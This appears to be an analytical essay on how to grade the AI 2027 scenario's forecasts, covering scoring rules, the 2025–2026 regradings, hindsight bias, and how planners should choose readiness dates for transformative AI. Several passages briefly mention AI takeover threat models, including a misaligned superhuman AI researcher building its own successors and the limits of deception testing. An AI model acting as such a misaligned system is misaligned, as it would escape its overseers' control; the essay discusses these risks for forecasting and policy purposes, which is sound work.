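Suppose forecaster A gave a 20% chance that a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive by the end of 2027, roughly the lowest figure among AI 2027's authors, and forecaster B gave a 2% chance. If the date passes without an SC, the evidence favours B by about 1.2 to 1, because B gave that outcome 98% and A gave it 80%. A reader who had trusted the two equally should then be 55% confident in B. If an SC does arrive by then, the evidence favours A by ten to one, and the same reader should be 91% confident in A. It would take eleven or twelve independent forecasts like this one, each with no arrival, to cancel out the evidence from one arrival.

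Scoring rules turn the comparison between a forecast and the outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules.

| Outcome by the end of 2027 | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | A's log score | B's log score |
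|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SC | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| SC arrives | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.61 | 3.91 |

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score, which can't exceed 1. Someone who had given the SC zero probability would receive an infinite logarithmic penalty if it arrived.

If A's 20% is exactly right, B will still get the better score four times out of five. Over many such events, A would have the better average Brier score (0.160 to B's 0.192, where lower is better), because B scores so badly when the event happens. But 2027 will happen only once, so A will probably get the worse score despite giving the more accurate probability.

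A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because both outcomes are compatible with a 20% chance. If a forecaster gave twenty independent events a 20% chance each and none happened, that would be strong evidence of poor calibration, because a calibrated forecaster has only about a 1% chance of such a run. But twenty forecasts about AI seldom provide that much evidence, because they tend to fail together. For example, a stall in AI progress would delay both automated coding and automated research.

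A miss counts more against a forecaster who gave a higher probability. Kokotajlo gave an SC nearly a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so if none arrives, the result would favour B over him by almost two to one. A miss would count more against the group's newer forecast. If one person gives a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and a sceptic gives it 10%, then its failure to arrive that year favours the sceptic by 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to one.

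A quiet 2027 wouldn't vindicate every sceptic, because the authors and their critics partly agreed about what was most likely. *My AI predictions for 2027* lists things that AI still wouldn't do by the end of that year, such as generating great business ideas or making important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. One of AI 2027's authors replied that most of the list matched their own median expectations. (AI's discoveries in mathematics during 2026 suggest that both were too cautious about breakthroughs.)

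### Testing the story before its date

A detailed scenario like AI 2027 makes many early predictions, which readers can check without waiting for 2027. Without them, the forecast would seem impossible to falsify, because the authors could answer every miss by pointing to the 80% chance they gave other outcomes. AI 2027 gave dated figures for benchmark scores, company revenue, computing power and the amount by which AI would speed up research. If AI had stopped improving in the summer of 2025, the scenario would have looked much less likely by the end of that year.

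These early predictions can support the scenario only where people with rival views expected something else. A reader of Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, complained that AI 2027 tells two stories, one in which life continues fairly normally until early 2027, and another in which AI then leaps from doing well on benchmarks to taking over most office work. Getting the first story right doesn't show that the second will follow. The newsletter had argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something messier would make much the same predictions until very capable AI exists. Lifland thought this went too far. He expected a good deal of evidence to appear before then, but none that was clearly decisive, and he worried that people would therefore not change their minds.

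Lifland seems right, because one early measurement, how much AI speeds up AI research, separates the two views fairly well. The second half of the scenario depends on this speedup, and many sceptics expect bottlenecks to keep it small. A scenario that predicted every benchmark correctly but got the speedup wrong would have failed its most important early test.

Other parts of the story are harder to test. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading commented that benchmarks and revenue get numerical grades, while nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. That is slightly too strong, because researchers can test for particular kinds of deception. However, passing those tests doesn't show that a model is safe in general.

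### The February 2026 grading

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, they estimated a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the story, so 0.5 means events are moving half as fast as the scenario predicted. They put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

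| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Largest training run | Continued growth | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5's, from February 2025 |

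The coding results could reasonably support calling the scenario either accurate or much too fast, depending on the measure used. On SWE-bench Verified, AI gained only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder (SC) arrived in March 2027. The same measurements showed growth at only 0.66 times the pace in the faulty graph originally shared.

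The financial results were also mixed. In their comments in Second Thoughts, the authors give a combined figure of 80% for revenue and valuation, and 44% for valuation alone. If 80% is a simple average, revenue was at about 116%. Revenue is the better measure for this purpose because customers pay for what AI does now, whereas valuation reflects what investors hope it will do.

The lowest score was for AI's speed-up of research, which Second Thoughts had called the most important part of the forecast. Second Thoughts estimated that the speed-up was only 17% of the predicted amount. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score was so low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story.

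In an invented example, a forecaster thinks AI makes research 15% faster and predicts that this will rise to 25% by the end of the year. Later evidence shows that the speed-up was 7% at the start and 17% at the end. It grew by ten percentage points, as predicted, but ended only two points above the forecaster's original estimate of 15%. Measured from that estimate, progress was 0.2 times as fast as predicted.

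The reply defends the predicted trend well, but the predicted level was still too high. AI therefore has further to improve before it can automate research. The authors accepted in August that events were behind schedule in this respect.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. A plain average of the fifteen individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to summarise each category first and then combine the categories, which gave less flattering results, from 58% to 66%. They argued, sensibly, that the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and that capability can be tracked more directly.

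### From a pace to a date

The grading assumes that the takeoff lasts through 2027, beginning about 21 months after the scenario's publication and ending in superintelligence after about 32. At 65% of that speed, the takeoff begins after 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months and ends after 32 ÷ 0.65 = 49 months. The grading gives the result as late 2027 to mid-2029.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
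|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | June 2028 |

The choice of average alone can move the start by eleven months. The choice of starting point matters less. Counting from March 2027, when the story's SC appears, would move the start at 65% by three months, from December 2027 to March 2028.

A constant multiplier also assumes that progress will stay at the 65% seen in 2025 until superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo first adjusted the AI Futures Model to match the dates above without a slowdown in the growth of training compute and staff, then added the slowdown. This moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

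The multiplier can also be too pessimistic. It lengthens the takeoff from 11 months to 17, but slow progress on a coding benchmark in 2025 is weak evidence of how fast automated researchers would improve. It also can't account for changes in speed. AI's contribution to research had the lowest score in February, yet by November Lifland and colleagues estimated it was five months ahead of the scenario.

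An average grade can even hide an error in the number that matters most. A reader of the February grading gave the example of Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which centred on the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of its premises held up, including the growth in computing power, but its date now looks about twenty years too late. Someone who graded it by counting correct assumptions would still have given it high marks. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% to a 243-fold one.

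### The August 2026 regrading

By August the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to Lifland and colleagues, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. Kokotajlo used about 75%. They calculated that an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo moved his own AC forecast one month earlier in response, which seems a reasonable adjustment given how rough the method is.

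The February and August figures aren't strictly comparable, because the authors dropped old predictions. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which was among the worst misses, and the late-2025 computing figures, which had mostly been on schedule. Dropping them makes it hard to tell how much of the rise came from faster progress, but some of it probably did. A few months after the first grading, revenue was further ahead of the scenario, and valuations had roughly caught up with it.

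The largest error was about public attention to AI, which had barely changed in the survey the authors used. When they discussed the update, they considered whether they should have left this measure out, since public worry doesn't make AI more capable. Leaving it out would have raised the estimated pace. Public attention is relevant to grading the scenario as a whole, but not to calculating when AI will arrive.

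The authors' predictions about rivalry were also less accurate than those about coding. They thought their chapter on early 2026, about automated coding, had held up very well. But they had seen no sign of the Chinese government bringing the country's AI projects together, as it does in the next chapter. They had also predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead, but by February its lead was at most about two months.

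An outside check had reached a similar result much earlier. In autumn 2025, six months after AI 2027's publication, *Checking in on AI-2027* estimated that progress was about one month behind the scenario, which works out to about 83% of its pace.

### How other forecasters did

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 and chose how to grade its predictions, so other people's forecasts are a useful comparison. In a survey by AI Digest, 421 people predicted the values of several measures at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project analysed the answers together, so this evidence isn't fully independent. The last column applies the pace method to the survey's figures.

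| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
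| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.1 |

Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, yet AI matched or beat their median forecast on four of the five benchmarks. Both they and AI 2027 overestimated performance on SWE-bench Verified and the level of public concern. Their revenue forecast was too low, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure. A more recent figure was $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only about $19 billion.

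Respondents who expected transformative AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results one year ahead no more accurately than those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A good record on these predictions is therefore weak evidence that someone's predicted date for transformative AI is right, whether that date is early or late.

The survey also shows how little a few questions reveal about calibration. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for autonomous AI. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If the weapons rating alone had stayed the same, the average would have been 0.12.

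Over a longer period, most people underestimated AI progress, whereas AI 2027 overestimated it. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

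Forecasts with stated probabilities allow a fairer test. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) graded ten such forecasts made in January, arranged in five pairs. Each pair had an easier task that AI was given about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one given about 20%. If the forecasts were well calibrated, AI would be expected to manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by then.

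By the middle of August, AI had clearly or probably done three of the easier tasks, including finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem in the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably done one of the harder ones, producing mathematics good enough for a leading journal, although it was still bad at writing papers. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding. The post estimated that progress was 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but warned that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. The forecasts already looked about as accurate as they should have at the end of the year, more than four months later, which suggests that they were somewhat too cautious.

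### The record of *What 2026 looks like*

Kokotajlo's 2021 story covers the years up to 2026, which are almost over. An outside reader graded its first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*.

| Year | Totally correct | Partly correct or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share marked totally correct fell from 78% to 44%, as expected when each year of a story depends on the last. The reader also rated how difficult each prediction was, and every wrong one was rated at least speculative for 2021. The predictions averaged 1.43 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 2. Isaac Asimov's predictions scored 0.82 on the same scale, though he was looking 36 years ahead on average. The grades are rough, since the reader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition.

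Collier (2026) went through the whole story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo agreed that he had expected too much AI propaganda and too many new chip factories, and had wrongly thought that companies would train AI agents on video games. Some of his predictions were too cautious. He had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, and he now put the number in the billions. Astral Codex Ten noted that American restrictions on chip exports to China came in late 2022, about a year and a half earlier than in his story.

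Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions held up while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. The same seems true of AI 2027 so far. Its outcome in late 2027 depends heavily on what two governments do, so Kokotajlo's record supports the scenario's technical predictions more than its ending.

When Collier asked how much this record should raise her confidence in AI 2027, Kokotajlo said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The newer scenario covers fewer years but more technological change, including AI that automates its own research. There is also a selection effect, since many people made predictions about AI in 2021 and readers now study his because they came out well. But luck is unlikely to explain his whole record, because he described the progression from text predictors to chatbots to agents in roughly the right years.

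### How knowing the outcome distorts the grade

Once people know what happened, they find it hard to judge how likely it was beforehand. Baruch Fischhoff showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Students read a short account of an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing the result. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred, then asked them how likely each outcome had been.

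The group that didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, while students who thought the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. In another experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the result, and the bias remained.

A reader in 2028 who knows that no SC arrived will probably find it hard to see why anyone gave it 20%, while one who knows that it did arrive may wonder how anyone gave it only 2%. People also misremember their own forecasts. Before Richard Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events. Afterwards, when students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

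Outcomes also affect how people judge a decision. In the first study in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had 20 students rate 15 medical decisions. In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation for a 55-year-old man. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Across all five studies, people rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well, even though they knew everything the decision-maker had known. Those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings.

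Whether setting AI 2027 in that year was a good decision depends on what its authors knew in early 2025. The outcome is still evidence about their probabilities, but a miss shifts the odds against a 20% forecast by a factor of only 1.2.

### What to settle before grading

The best protection against both biases is to write down how a forecast will be judged before the outcome is known. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It marks three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and it states what evidence would reverse each verdict. The criteria for three of the AI Futures Project's forecasts follow.

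| Forecast | Date of forecast | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC by the end of 2027 | April 2025 | At least about 20% from each author, nearly 50% from Kokotajlo | The published models assumed no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption |
| SAR in 2027 | November 2026 | "Likely" | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 | November 2026 | 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster | The same |

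A grader has to use the milestone that the forecasters named. The grader also needs a way to find out whether it has arrived, because a company might have a superhuman coder (SC) or a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) months before it tells anyone. Outsiders without access like METR's may have to wait a while before they can grade the scenario.

"Likely" should be stated as a probability, because a miss would be unremarkable at 55% and a serious failure at 90%. Each forecaster's published probability should be scored separately, since a single grade for the group would hide how the forecasters differed.

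A forecast is void if its condition is broken. The 2025 survey had a fourth risk question, about AI's powers of persuasion, but nobody could grade it because OpenAI had removed that category from its framework. The November forecasts could have a similar problem, because there is no agreed length for a "substantial" pause. If companies pause for three months in 2027 and a SAR arrives in February 2028, the forecasters could call the forecast void and their critics could call it wrong. They could avoid that argument by agreeing now on how long a pause has to be to count as substantial.

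The date also has to have passed before anyone can call a forecast a miss. For these forecasts, that means 1 January 2028 at the earliest, although the arrival of transformative AI could settle any of them during 2027.

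## Which date to plan for

People who have to prepare for transformative AI can't wait until 2028, when graders can judge AI 2027, to decide when to be ready. The best date depends on how likely each arrival date is and how bad it would be to be early or late. If a government sets up an emergency team for AI too early, it pays for idle staff and for plans that go out of date. If it sets up the team too late, the country faces the most dangerous period without one.

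### The cost-ratio rule

Let each year of being early cost a and each year of being late cost b, and let F(r) be the chance that AI has arrived by the readiness date r. The best date is where the expected cost stops falling:

Expected cost: C(r) = a × (expected years early) + b × (expected years late)

Slope: C′(r) = −a(1 − F(r)) + bF(r) = 0, so F(r) = a / (a + b)

Getting ready one day later saves a day's worth of *a* if AI hasn't arrived by then, and adds a day's worth of *b* if it has. Waiting is worthwhile until the expected saving equals the expected loss. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) credits this statistical result to work from 1978 and 1997, and mentions its use in connecting renewable energy to electricity grids.

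The table applies the rule to the log-normal example with σ = 1 and a median wait of 4 years from the end of 2026.

| Cost of a year late, compared with a year early | Chance of arrival by the best date | Best readiness date |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 80% | 9.3 years (spring 2036) |
| The same | 50% | 4.0 years (end of 2030) |
| Twice as much | 33% | 2.6 years (summer 2029) |
| Four times as much | 20% | 1.7 years (September 2028) |
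| Nine times as much | 10% | 1.1 years (early 2028) |

If being late is four times as bad as being early, the best date to plan for is the 20th percentile, which in this example is only about three months after the mode. Planning for the mode gives an expected loss less than 1% above the minimum, while planning for the median gives one about a third higher. The mode does well only because it happens to be close to the 20th percentile. It would be the best date if being late were a little over five times as bad as being early.

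A person can sensibly prepare for a fast scenario while thinking it is probably too fast. For example, Alexander's announcement in Astral Codex Ten put the dates in AI 2027 at about the 20th percentile. In April 2025, a planner who considered preparing too late four times as bad as preparing too early could have used those dates and still agreed with Lifland that a superhuman coder would more likely come after 2027.

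Nobody has measured a or b for transformative AI, but only their ratio matters, and a rough estimate of it is often enough. Raising the ratio from four to nine moves the best date by seven months. Like the median, the best date doesn't depend on how late the late cases are, but it depends heavily on the chance of arrival in the next two years.

### When the rule fails

The derivation assumes that two years of lateness are twice as bad as one. That is reasonable for a retraining programme, but not for a defence against a catastrophe that nobody can undo. If being late at all causes a fixed loss L, the planner should stop waiting when

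f(r) / (1 − F(r)) = a / L

The left side is the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives, given that it hasn't arrived yet. If the loss L equals the cost of ten years of early readiness, the best date to plan for in the example is about July 2027, when the chance of arrival is only 2%. A larger loss moves the date closer to the present.

Preparation may also take too long to finish by the best date. If it takes three years in the example, AI has a 39% chance of arriving first. Every month after the best date adds to the expected loss, so the planner should start at once. A smaller, faster plan may also help, as may anything that delays AI's arrival.

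The rule sets the date once, but most planners can revise it. If the milestone has not been reached by the end of 2027 and nothing else changes, the four-to-one date moves from September 2028 to February 2029.

### Ord's case for a portfolio

One readiness date can suit one project, but a government or research field has many projects that take different amounts of time. Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, therefore recommends a mix of work that covers early and late arrival. He also warns against using uncertainty as permission to believe whatever is convenient. He gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because experts also consider that credible.

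In the interview with Wiblin, Ord said a sensible town would make an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, because earthworks to divert the lava would take more than a year. It would also start on the earthworks, because the eruption may be ten years away. With AI, waiting for the experts to agree would be a mistake, because the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is almost here.

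Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to hedge against early arrival. People who already work on AI safety hedge strongly, and he worries that some have gone further and are betting on early arrival. They may neglect work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or rising to a senior job in government.

Ord used to think there was no time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his book on risks to humanity's future. A book takes about five years to have much effect, counting the writing, the publisher's delays and a year or more for people to read it. But he gave transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep 80% of its expected value. He might feel foolish if transformative AI arrived first, but that wouldn't make the decision to write the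 book wrong.

The argument is sound, but the 80% depends on Ord's unusually broad distribution. In the running example, AI has a 59% chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps only 41% of its value. To be the better choice, it would have to be worth about 2.4 times as much as a project that pays off immediately, compared with 1.25 times on Ord's numbers. Many long projects would meet even the higher threshold. For example, in 2009 Ord helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give much of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he estimates that its effect has been thousands of times what he could have achieved alone.

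An unfinished project may also be useful. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that capable AI could take up an incomplete research agenda, and that without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This argument applies better to basic research than to a half-written book or an unsigned treaty. It also assumes that somebody will be able to direct the AI and trust the results.

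A longer wait also changes which projects are useful. Ord points out that a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but might be the most important project if it were ten years away. He would give less weight to plans built around today's leading companies and politicians, since they may not be in charge by 2035.

### The case for concentrating on early arrival

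Ord's critics mostly accept his broad distribution but disagree with him about where effort does the most good. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) worked through the case of someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make their work from 2029 through 2036 40% more useful.

If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, this person has seven years of work without the degree or five years with it at 1.4 times the usefulness, so the two options tie. Replacing the single date with a distribution puts the degree slightly ahead. tlevin then asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI, using Ryan Greenblatt's estimates that 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Finally, tlevin counts work before 2029 as three times as effective as work in the following eight years.

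| What counts | Value without the degree | Value with the degree |
|---|---|---|
| Years of work before the end of 2033 | 7 | 7 |
| Importance of the decisions up to 2036 | 60 | 63 |
| The same, with work before 2029 counted three times | 90 | 63 |

The factor of three is uncertain, since tlevin adapted it from a survey that asked a slightly different question. But the answer changes at a factor of only 1.2, so this degree isn't worthwhile for someone who thinks early work is even modestly more effective. A degree that doubled the person's usefulness would break even at a factor of three. The conclusion depends at least as much on the person and the course as on AI timelines.

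Early work may be more effective, mainly because few people are doing it. If transformative AI doesn't arrive until the late 2030s, governments will probably have noticed the danger by then and put far more people to work on it. Planning for a near date is also easier, because the companies, political leaders and technical methods are mostly known.

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney adds that switching from short-term to long-term plans is easier than the reverse, because a late arrival leaves time to switch. This doesn't hold for work that has to happen in sequence, such as building a movement, because nobody can rush it at the end. Delaney tentatively suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of arrival dates, which in the running example falls in spring 2029. The cost-ratio rule gives the same date if being late is about 2.3 times as bad as being early.

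Delaney's list also shows why people with the same timelines can choose opposite plans. Someone who thinks AI will probably go well may expect most disasters to happen in the fastest cases, and so should work on those. Someone who thinks disaster is very likely may expect humanity to survive only if AI comes slowly, and so should prepare for the slow cases, where the work might succeed.

### The case for later dates

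Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill estimated how good the future would be in each case if AI didn't take over. They did this by multiplying their estimates of the chances of avoiding other failures, such as a handful of people seizing power, a catastrophic war or the spread of bad values.

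| Automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The two sets of estimates differ almost fivefold for 2027, but both peak in 2035. An early arrival makes it easier for a small group to seize power, and a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth about 30% to 50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, so concentrating on 2027 makes sense only for someone who can reduce the risk of a takeover by that much more in that case.

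Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers may well be able to do useful work before the end of 2027. They think funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by then. They tentatively favour planning for dates around 2045 for people trying to improve futures in which AI doesn't take over.

They admit that making the estimates on another day could have changed the order, and they deliberately left out how likely each date is. That omission matters more now than when they wrote in January. A reader who raised the chance of automated research in 2027 from 10% to 50% after METR's report on Anthropic should give that case five times as much weight, which easily outweighs a difference of 30% to 50%. But the advice to funders may still hold, since a higher probability doesn't make the money easier to spend in a year.

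### Changing the arrival date

Lifland and colleagues concluded from their November forecast that it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development. Ideally, they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) reliably share human goals, and that if a company used a misaligned SAR to build its successors, everyone would be in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training method. In the terms of the cost-ratio rule, they think preparation can't be finished in time and the harm from being late may be irreversible.

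Dario Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would delay a SAR by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version that Anthropic has agreed to try would delay a SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days.

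These estimates are medians from wide distributions, and they come from a model whose predictions had just failed to match the evidence from Anthropic. Still, a delay of a few months is small if the preparation needs years, as Lifland thinks it does. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe, which a timeline forecast can't settle.

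Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on 2027 being decisive and has no fallback. He hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company built it that year. His first criterion would rule out Ord's book and nearly everything else that takes five years if it were applied to single projects. It makes more sense for a government or a whole field, where some people can prepare for 2027 while others work on what will matter in 2035. If he means it that way, he and Ord largely agree.

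A moratorium on superintelligence would have drawbacks if the danger turned out to be further away. Ord wants one, but he told Wiblin that it could provoke a backlash, let computing power pile up, or leave many developers just below the limit and ready to race when it ended. He also thinks a long moratorium might become normal and discourage investment, which would make it easier to maintain. A government that wants the moratorium to last has to decide before it begins how to control the supply of chips, and Ord suggests starting with the few companies that make chipmaking equipment.
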